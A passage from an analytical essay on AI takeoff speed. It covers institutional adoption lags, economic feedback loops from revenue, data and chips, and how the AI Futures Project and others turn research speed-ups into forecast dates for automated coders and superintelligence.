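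The gap between activity and results is clearest in software, because programmers adopted AI early. Narayanan points to companies where AI now writes nearly all of the code. They ship software moderately faster, but he finds it unclear whether their users are better off. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, although many people had expected a year earlier that software engineers would be obsolete once AI wrote nearly all of the code.

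This evidence supports the claim that institutions have lagged so far. It can't show how long the lag will last, because the effects could be this small in the first years of either slow or fast diffusion.

### Could organisations adapt faster this time?

Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can follow written instructions, use the software a firm already has and ask a colleague when it gets stuck. If agents became good enough, a firm could add them much as it adds new staff, without first redesigning everything around them. The huge AI workforces that Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional would consist of such agents.

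Such agents would greatly weaken the electrification analogy. But even human recruits need access to confidential records, someone to check their work and time to learn how things are really done. A firm that hired ten new people for every existing employee would have to reorganise, however talented the new people were. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made quick, while regulation and other outside constraints hold back the rest.

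The disagreement is about whether AI agents can take over the work between tasks, which Narayanan expects people to keep. If agents can learn this work by watching colleagues and making mistakes, they could spread quickly as ready-made workers. They will spread slowly, even if they are very capable, if the work depends on trust, legal responsibility or knowledge that nobody has written down. Current surveys can't test his prediction because today's agents still fail at a lot of ordinary work.

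New firms could avoid much of the problem by organising themselves around agents from the start. Something similar happened with electricity. Fast-growing industries were building new factories anyway, so they could adopt the better layout first. New firms would still need time to win customers. If they started with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, which would be very fast, they would need more than five years to reach half. Software firms might grow that fast, but a new hospital would need buildings, licences and patients' trust, which AI cannot supply directly.

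AI might also help slow institutions speed up. Krier wants courts, regulators and civil society to adopt it, as they had to adopt the internet, and thinks this is one of the best ways to prepare for what is coming. A regulator with good agents could read applications in hours instead of months, which would help where delays come from a shortage of staff.

AI would help less where people disagree. An agent can draft a planning decision quickly, but neighbours may still object to it, and a court may still have to hear them. AI can even add to the work. Narayanan and Kapoor point to legal services, where strong competition means that better tools can lead to an arms race between the two sides. If both use agents to file more motions, the judge has more to read. Some of the delay is also justified, since institutions often move slowly to give people a say.

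### Which takeoffs could run ahead, and for how long

How far AI capabilities could get ahead of other institutions depends on what AI companies need from the rest of the world to keep improving AI. Nobody has measured this lead, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| Kind of capability | What AI companies need from outside | Possible lead over institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, programming, mathematics | Mainly chips, electricity and money | Several years, perhaps more than ten |
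| General office and professional work | Also feedback from real workplaces | Several years if skills carry over from programming, much less if AI has to learn them on the job |
| Laboratory science, medicine, manufacturing | Also experiments, equipment and often permits | Short for skills that need physical trials, longer for theory and design |

The first kind could clearly run ahead, and to some extent already has, since programming agents have improved much faster than most firms have changed. "Several years" is a guess based on how long steady adoption can take. If a fifth of firms used AI and the share rose by half a percentage point a month, it would take five years to reach half of them, and those firms would still have to redesign their work. It would be hard for a lead to last decades, because AI companies would have to keep finding money all that time while institutions changed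 as slowly as they did with electricity and the wider economy changed little.

The exact length of the lag hardly matters for the fastest forecasts. If AI went from automating programming to superintelligence in a year, most courts and companies would barely have changed by then, whether they needed five years to adapt or 40. The more important question would be whether superintelligence could then shorten the rest of the lag, and electrification and current surveys offer little evidence about that.

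Some effects of a capability takeoff wouldn't depend on organisations adapting. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm with AI without a slow adoption process. A criminal can use a new model to find weaknesses in a hospital's computers on the day it comes out, while the hospital may need months to approve and install a defence. Cunningham and colleagues similarly worry that if laws and democratic procedures fall behind, political elites could gain a temporary burst of power and use it to capture the institutions meant to restrain them.

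## Does adoption across the economy feed back into AI development?

Adoption across the economy could speed up AI development by bringing in revenue, producing data, and letting AI help design and make chips. Slow adoption delays the revenue. If a bank takes five years to redesign its work around agents, AI companies wait five years for much of the bank's money, which they could have spent on chips. All three feedback loops are slower than the one inside an AI company.

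### Revenue and investment

An AI company earns more money from a better model, spends it on chips, and uses the chips to develop the next model. Cunningham and colleagues think it is obvious that this already happens at individual AI companies.

The delay depends on where the chips come from. A company can rent spare chips within weeks if any are available. A new data centre takes very roughly one to three years to plan, power and build, and training a model there takes months more. Much of the revenue from a 2026 model may therefore not affect new models until 2028 or later.

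Investors can shorten the delay by paying before customers do, and they cover much of the leading AI companies' spending. This lets spending rise before adoption does, but it also makes the loop depend on expectations, which can be wrong. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei on why Anthropic can't just buy $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027: the company would go bankrupt if revenue then grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the tenfold growth came a year late.

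Investors are wary of such bets too. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will prefer to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns before going further. Bigger projects also take longer to build, which slows growth even if every step pays off. Growth averages 3.2-fold a year if a tenfold step takes two years, but 2.2-fold if it takes three.

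AI revenue and capital spending are already very large. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Both figures project recent sales over a full year, so neither company had earned that much in twelve months. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026).

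OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is less than a fifth of the $725 billion. The comparison is loose, because the four firms also build for other purposes and have AI customers of their own. But most of the money for new data centres is clearly not coming from people who pay for ChatGPT and Claude.

### Is revenue growth accelerating?

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Benjamin Todd treated revenue as his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 its annualised growth was eightfold.

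Combined revenue growth could accelerate without any company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If OpenAI keeps growing 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in a year that Anthropic starts with 10% of the total, and 6.8-fold in a year that it starts with half. Todd therefore wanted to see how fast Anthropic would grow after catching up with OpenAI, when it could no longer gain as much by taking market share.

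Later reports don't settle whether OpenAI's revenue growth is accelerating. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) provides the baseline. By mid-August 2026, annualised revenue was above $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. That is about threefold growth a year, which is not an acceleration. Axios's figure of $70 billion, only six weeks later, would make it more than fivefold, but Axios and The Business Times may not be measuring the same thing.

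Todd also watched the price of computing power, which had historically fallen about 30% a year but rose 30% over four months in early 2026. If a company's revenue doubles while computing power costs 30% more, the company can buy only about 1.5 times as much. But high prices make new data centres more profitable, so they may lead to more chips later.

### Data from real use

When a model fails at customers' work, its developer can turn the failures into practice tasks for the next model or, where customers allow it, train on corrected answers. In programming this might take weeks or a few months, because bugs often show up quickly and the developer needs only another round of post-training. In medicine or construction, where mistakes surface slowly, it could take years.

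Data of this kind matters more if companies are running out of text. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that they are running out sooner than older rules of thumb suggested. According to a well-known 2022 result, a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many newer models use only a small part of their parameters at a time, and for these the best ratio might be 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a very large model trained in 2026 would need 400 trillion tokens. The unfiltered Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion before 2023.

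Customers' conversations can't easily fill a gap of that size, but a company can learn from them which skills to teach its models. The company may also be able to make the data itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems could help design the practice tasks used in post-training, which would make outside use less important. They also cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress works like having more data, in which case there might be no shortage. AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so it is hard to say how strong this feedback loop is.

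### Better and cheaper chips

Chan and colleagues note that better chips already run better chip-design tools. AI could strengthen this loop by doing more of the design work and, eventually, running factories and building the machines inside them.

This is the slowest route. Even if AI finished a design in a week, manufacturers would still have to test it and produce it in volume, which might take a year or two. A new chip factory takes several years. But new factories increase the number of chips, which extra revenue can't do by itself. When several AI companies use that revenue to bid for the same chips, they mostly push up the price.

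### Feedback between research sectors

Even if each of these loops is too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, together they might sustain one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, April 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

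A simplified case with two sectors shows how this works. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software raises the rate of further software improvements by 0.9%, and a 1% improvement in chips raises the rate of further chip improvements by 0.5%. Both effects are below 1%, so neither sector can accelerate alone. Software falls short by 0.1 and chips by 0.5. Now suppose that 1% better software also raises the rate of chip improvements by 0.3%, and 1% better chips raise the rate of software improvements by 0.2%. The product of these two cross-sector effects (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06) is greater than the product of the two shortfalls (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05), so the sectors accelerate together.

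When one sector is already close to the threshold, fairly weak links to another can be enough to cross it. This may help explain a result from the paper's simple simulation, which is based on trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research and only 5% automation of research elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years.

Full automation of software research is a very large assumption, and Ord's objection to infinite growth applies here too. The simulation is weaker evidence for any particular date than for the claim that a little automation in other sectors can matter a lot. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

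### The three-part condition

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, apply the same approach to AI. With the economic loops included, acceleration is self-sustaining if the sum of three numbers is above 1:

- the core loop, in which better models help to find better algorithms;
- the loop through training compute and data, in which better models raise output, and the extra output pays for more of both;
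- the loop through research compute, in which the extra output pays for chips to run experiments and AI researchers.

The loop through training compute and data doesn't need better algorithms. If this loop's gain were above 1 on its own, AI capabilities would accelerate because revenue from better models would fund bigger training runs.

"Output" here can mean the output of a whole economy, the revenue of one AI company, or a company's budget, including money from investors. In a rough calculation, the choice makes a very large difference. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it uses the paper's formula and its figure of 6.5 for how strongly capabilities respond to training compute.

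If a company's revenue grows tenfold while its models gain 15 points on the ECI, which is about a year's progress at the recent pace, its revenue doubles about every 4.5 points. Doubling training compute also adds about 4.5 points, so the company can then afford to double its compute again. In natural logarithms, revenue grows by about 0.15 per point and each unit increase in compute adds about 6.5 points, which multiply to about 1.0.

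Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years, during which the ECI would rise about 45 points. On these figures, doubling training compute would raise output across the whole economy by less than 0.1%.

| Case | Growth in output per ECI point (log scale) | Loop through training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI company, revenue up tenfold per 15 points | 0.15 | 1.0 |
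| AI company, revenue up threefold per 15 points | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Whole economy, output up 0.8% per 45 points | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

The loop could therefore greatly affect a company's budget long before it was visible in GDP. The leading companies typically grow threefold a year, according to data that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Adding the resulting 0.5 to their 0.56 for the core loop would bring the total just above 1, so the two loops together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The loop through research compute would increase the total further.

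None of this is an estimate of how strong the loops are. The calculation attributes all of a company's revenue growth to better models, but some of it comes from new products, more sales staff and customers who leave a rival. When Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI, its budget grows but the industry's total budget doesn't. Competition may also push prices down if every company's models gain 15 points together.

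Compute also doesn't follow revenue as closely as the formula implies. Since investors fund much of the spending, a company's revenue can grow tenfold while its stock of chips grows much less, or the other way round. And OpenAI and Anthropic buy so much that their orders may raise the price of chips and electricity for everyone, including themselves.

The figure for the whole economy is no more certain, because it is executives' forecast rather than a measured effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots and estimated that the benefit to users far exceeds the companies' revenue. That benefit gives the companies no extra money for chips unless they find a way to charge for it.

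### What GATE adds

The three-part condition leaves out how long each loop takes. *GATE* (2025), a computer model from Epoch AI, simulates the whole economy over time. Its first part turns investment in chips and research into effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The second calculates how many tasks AI can do with that compute and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The last part turns their work into economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

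GATE also makes rapid expansion costly. A society that tries to double its stock of chips in a year pays more per chip than one that does it gradually. This treats delays more realistically than a formula that turns money into computing power immediately.

The treatment of investors is less realistic. A single benevolent planner makes all the decisions and, in the basic version, knows in advance how well AI will work. Such a planner would never face Amodei's risk of bankruptcy. Users can add uncertainty about AI progress or make the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research, and either change would tend to reduce investment. GATE doesn't include data as a separate input, so it can't show whether customer feedback matters. It also leaves out productivity gains unrelated to AI.

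### If computing power grows more slowly

If customers or investors pay less than AI companies hope, computing power will grow more slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how this would affect METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and that finding better algorithms depends only on compute for experiments. Under these assumptions, growth in compute determines how fast both improve. If compute grew half as fast, a horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14.

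The paper checks one part of this model by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models. Within each family, the versions use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. It levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the paper doesn't treat the evidence as decisive.

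They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which the press reported in 2025. These imply that compute will keep growing at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth has slowed.

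The forecast's dates are outdated. It starts from a doubling time of seven months, while more recent estimates are closer to four, and OpenAI's revenue and plans have changed since 2025. The link between compute growth and progress is more useful, but it assumes that research labour, whether human or AI, doesn't limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption rules out acceleration through software alone, so their forecast can't be evidence against such acceleration.

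In the longer run, spending on AI could outgrow the economy that pays for it. Cunningham and colleagues call this the possibility that "we 'run out of GDP'", a phrase from a paper by Halperin, unpublished as of September 2026. If the four large technology firms' capital spending kept growing 77% a year from $725 billion, it would reach about a third of today's world output by 2033 and exceed all of it by 2036. Long before then, either AI would have to make the whole economy grow much faster, or the growth in spending would have to slow. At that point, the tiny figure for the whole economy would matter more than the large one for a single company. Local opposition to data centres could slow spending much sooner.

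### Acceleration without customers

Adoption matters much less if AI companies can speed up AI progress with the chips they already have. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which AI progress feeds back into research, neither of which requires organisations such as hospitals or banks to use AI. Gains in capability let AI do more kinds of research task. Gains in efficiency let the same chips do more research on the tasks AI can already do, which is like having a growing population of automated researchers.

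The three-part condition allows for this. If AI had no effect on the economy, the two economic loops would drop out, leaving only the core loop. A company whose core loop was above 1 would need only enough money to pay for staff, electricity and chip rental. If the acceleration took a year, it might be over before most of the data centres ordered at the start were ready.

However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a reason to doubt that efficiency is enough. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. That is hard to believe, and if it is false, a company may need much more capable models before it can automate the hardest research. Better algorithms might provide them, but if the company needs much bigger training runs, it will need outside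 money again.

The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the core loop below 1 for now. While it stays there, outside money strongly influences how fast AI improves. A company that has ordered chips years ahead also needs a lot of money just to stay in business. If it had planned for tenfold revenue growth and got fivefold, it could run out of money before its research took off. Its chips and many of its researchers would probably go to a rival, so AI progress might slow for a while without stopping.

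## How do forecasters turn research speed-up into dates?

To put a date on a milestone, a forecaster has to estimate how much better AI needs to become and how quickly it is improving. If AI helps with its own development, progress speeds up as the models improve, so forecasters simulate it in small steps. At each step, they calculate how much the current AI speeds up research and advance the AI by the resulting amount.

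The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of this kind. It released its current model in December 2025 and updated its dates in April, August and November 2026.

### From compute to milestones

Tom Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy measures the distance between levels of AI capability in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Davidson guessed that AI able to automate every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to automate 20% of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing that gap takes four years. If AI's help raises the growth to thirtyfold a year, it takes about two years and eight months. In his simulations, AI automates more research as it crosses the gap, and his median crossing time was around three years.

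*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a series of milestones, including a superhuman coder and then a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). For each step between milestones, it estimates how long people would need without AI, then shortens that time using the AI progress multiplier. The multiplier, which counts only algorithmic progress, is estimated at about 5 for the coder and 25 for the SAR. If people alone would need four years to get from the coder to the SAR, a company whose multiplier rose smoothly from 5 to 25 would need about five months. In the scenario, a series of such steps leads from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027.

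In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the AI 2027 scenario's timeline was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because they also gave some weight to much later dates. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

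*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the team's next model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Ten months later, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that the team had lowered those estimates too much.

### Dating the automated coder

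The current model first estimates how capable AI must be before a company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coding tools. Nobody has seen an AI this capable, which the model calls an automated coder (AC), so the team takes a quantity it can measure today, guesses its value when AC arrives, and extends the trend to that value.

METR's time horizon was the original measure. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of about four hours at 80% reliability, according to a chart that Naam reproduces. If AC needs a horizon of one working month and the horizon doubles every four months, AC arrives a little under two years later. If it needs a working year, it arrives three years later. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a working year in about two years. Nobody knows the right threshold, and people strongly disagree about whether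 the doublings will get shorter. The AI Futures Project calls these "huge weaknesses", and in August it added two other measures.

One is revenue. The team assumes that the leading AI company's annualised revenue multiplies by the same factor with every extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then guesses what revenue would accompany AC. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the team expects this to slow and uses five- to sevenfold as its median for current growth. A badly wrong target need not move the date by much. For example, at sixfold growth from the $65 billion reported for Anthropic at the end of July, revenue would reach an illustrative target of $1 trillion in early 2028 and one of $3 trillion by that autumn. A bigger worry is that revenue also depends on how many chips a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margins, neither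 of which shows how well AI can code.

The team gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software engineers. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but the team thinks it has a better idea of how much uplift would correspond to AC.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the calculation uses uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI brings. The simple version assumes that this extra speed doubles at regular intervals. If a company's engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra speed doubles every five months, it grows from 0.5 to 1, then 2, then 4, so uplift is 2 after five months, 3 after ten and 5 after 15. Uplift reaches 20, the level at which Kokotajlo expects AC in this version, after 26 months. If the extra speed doubles only every ten months, uplift takes 30 months to reach 5 and more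 than four years to reach 20.

Kokotajlo's inputs in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Lifland and colleagues get May 2028 from these inputs. The other dates below come from changing one input at a time in the same formula.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| The extra doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
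| The extra doubles every 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Current uplift is only 1.2 | May 2029 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. In surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. But the second survey was about Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because he defers to colleagues who think the growth is slower.

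The full model uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, rather than assuming regular doublings. Growth in uplift looks roughly exponential while AC is far away and speeds up as AC gets closer. By Amdahl's law, even a few per cent of tasks that AI can't do would limit the speed of the whole. The team draws the curve so that AI can eventually do every task.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

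AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor than coding does. In the model, coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run. With a fixed number of chips, making coding twenty times faster might only double or triple the number of experiments.

How much the company learns from its experiments depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting the results. Taste becomes very important once AI has taken over the coding, because choosing better experiments needs no extra chips. More productive research raises algorithmic efficiency, though each gain is harder to find than the last. Together with any new chips, this produces a more capable AI with better taste, and the calculation repeats. The model reaches SAR when AI is good enough at research as well as coding. TED-AI, which is better than top experts at virtually all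 tasks, needs a wider range of skills, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to be much better than the best people.

The dates after AC depend heavily on two guesses about taste: how quickly it improves as models get more capable, and how much more the best human researchers get out of their experiments than the median researcher. In August the three forecasters, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, put this advantage at between 4 and 4.35 times. The model extends the pattern beyond human researchers. If the best researchers are three standard deviations above the median and four times as effective, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would be 64 times as effective. Nobody can check whether ideas that good exist, because no researcher has ever been that far above the median.

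The equations also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up chip production. Lifland manually shortens his takeoff forecast to allow for AI that designs and makes hardware and automates the wider economy. Halstead caps the length of takeoff at two, five or ten years in most of his simulations. These adjustments account for some of the slower feedback through industry, but the forecasters judge its size rather than calculate it.

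### What the forecasts assume about the company

Until August, the forecasting model let a company benefit from better algorithms without waiting to train a new AI model. Adding the training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspects that real research has other slow steps that the equations omit, so he makes the step from AC to TED-AI take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations.

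A company that is slow to start using its new models would lengthen takeoff in the same way. Suppose it needs four new models to get from AC to SAR and finishes one every two months. If staff have to wait a month for safety tests before using each model, the step takes 12 months instead of eight. This delay would matter less before AC, when people still do more of the research and progress depends less on having the newest model.

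The company also has to divide its chips between experiments, training and running agents. If it raises the agents' share from a quarter to a half, everything else loses a third of its computing power. The team's projections of total compute may be out of date too. Halstead noted in August that nobody had updated the model's inputs since December, and that he now expected more spending on AI.

Most important, all the forecasts since August have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by the company. The team's earlier documents implied that its dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some members had assumed there would be none.

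### Grading *AI 2027*

The team can also compare events with its own scenario. Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before *AI 2027*. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, his earlier post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, reads in hindsight like a "basically reasonable history of the last four years", though this is an admirer's judgment, published on the blog of one of the scenario's co-authors.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of each measure with its pace in the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging the individual predictions, rather than categories of prediction, gave 75%, but they considered this a worse guide. As more data arrived, they raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and in August the team gave a range of 70–90%.

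A pace of progress is easy to convert into a date. In the scenario, coding automation arrives at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the speed, 21 months become 28, so it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The takeoff to superintelligence takes all of 2027 in the scenario, but at 65% of the speed it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in chips and staff to delay progress, not counting any help from AI.

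Some of the scenario's less numerical predictions did well. It called its early 2026 section "Coding Automation", and it predicted that the best Chinese models would be six months behind the leaders, when they were in fact about seven months behind. The mid-2026 section did badly. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritise acquiring chips, but the team saw no sign that this had happened.

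The overall grade is less useful for judging the feedback, because it combines research uplift with other measures such as revenue and benchmark scores. In August, uplift was growing much more slowly than in the scenario and lagged further behind its pace than most other measures did, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change may be real progress, but its size over only three months also suggests that nobody had measured uplift well.

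### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In April Kokotajlo and colleagues made their AC dates more than a year earlier. One reason was a new version of METR's time-horizon tests. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, it showed horizons growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies could no longer expand it so quickly.

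| Stated in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AC | Medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the authors: likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | Authors' estimates: 35–65% before 2028 |

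The August medians differ partly because the forecasters trust the model to different degrees. Kokotajlo moved the model's AC date only one month earlier, to account for the *AI 2027* grading. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland worried about data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. He had some reason to worry, because the *AI 2027* model had given December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone when his own median was 2030, and in August he still thought 2030 was closer to the truth.

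In November, METR's report led all of them to expect SAR much sooner. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical pace. Under Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. They published the update five days after METR's report and warned that it might contain modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

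They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Estimated date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

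The first three methods leave out any *further* acceleration from automation, so if the trends they extend are right, their dates may be too late. The two dates for uplift per ECI point depend on whether AI was already helping much a year earlier. Davidson's newer, simple model gives superintelligence in about a year if software progress can sustain its own acceleration. That would put SAR in 2027 as well.

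The February date needs the most caution. The full model simulates many possible futures by varying its inputs, and the team discarded those that didn't match METR's finding. Very few of Kokotajlo's August simulations had shown a speed-up that large, so the remaining ones tend to combine extreme inputs. This filtering is reasonable if only the inputs were wrong, but if the equations are wrong, the remaining simulations could match November's speed-up by luck and still be badly wrong about 2027.

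There is some evidence of this problem. SAR arrived later when the team also required the simulations to have a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in the six months to November is already very fast, but most simulations that matched the November figure had grown even faster. The team looked for reasons why its model had missed the speed-up, but considered the analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions.

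### Extrapolating beyond the measured range

Forecasts from time horizons have to extend a trend far beyond the tasks METR has tested. Benjamin Todd estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, about eight to ten times the four hours METR's chart shows for Mythos Preview. He inferred this from Anthropic's version of the ECI, not from longer tests. The public version of the ECI has risen by about five points for each doubling of the time horizon.

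Naam calculates that, on real work, AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from the ECI and METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Some of the gap arises because METR's task times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast.

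A fixed gap, even a hundredfold one, would add only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each, and forecasters can allow for it by choosing a longer horizon as their threshold for AC. A growing gap is much worse, because real work then improves more slowly than the trend they are extending. Naam's data from June to October suggest that the gap is growing. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team had warned of a possible gap. The team's answer in August was to rely more on uplift, which is closer to real work.

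Time horizons also cover only some kinds of work. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* objects that METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and related fields, so rapid progress on them doesn't imply AI that can do every job. This objection applies more strongly to dates for TED-AI than for AC, which only has to code.

It is also unclear whether the trend curves upwards. In Epoch AI's comparison of trend lines, two separate straight lines did best on the three measures that had sped up, which looks more like a single change of pace than a continuing acceleration. But the data end in April 2026, so the analysis can't rule out that AI has recently begun to make the trend curve upwards.

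### Reliance on what staff report

The uplift method depends on people's estimates of their own productivity, which can be badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration is growing. If staff always report three times the real extra speed, the reported extra speed still doubles as often as the real extra speed. Kokotajlo also allows for exaggeration in the starting level, setting it at 2 when staff were reporting 4.

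This reply is sound but incomplete, because the two surveys' respondents aren't comparable. The first figure, 1.25, is the median among 30 people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, while the later figure is an average from a different survey. Some of the apparent growth could come from who answered. A small error in the first figure also has a large effect on the estimated growth rate. If the true uplift then was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the uplift above 1 doubled every 2.7 months instead of every two.

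More objective measurements may be slow to arrive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time taken for each task no longer measures how much AI helps.

A reader of the August update raised the more basic problem that AI might make engineers 20 times as fast and still produce nothing without them, in which case no company would want to dismiss them. The full model partly deals with this by taking into account which tasks AI can do alone. The simple version doesn't, since it treats a high enough uplift as proof that AI can work without people.

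### Judgement in the inputs

In August three colleagues used the same model and much the same evidence, but their AC medians were more than two years apart. Lifland's range was especially wide, with a 10% chance of AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance of AC after October 2070. Simplifying the model doesn't remove the uncertainty. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR reduced it to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032. His milestone is stricter than AC and his data are older, but 2032 is still far from the full model's November dates.

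The team's main defence in August was that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar AC dates. These methods aren't independent, because they share the same projections of compute and the same people choose the threshold for each. Kokotajlo was nonetheless struck that they had agreed "independently", and became slightly more confident. The team tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, although Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results before setting his. The team admits that it may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed its views. Three months later, METR's finding fell in the part of Kokotajlo's forecast that he had considered least likely, so he had been too confident.

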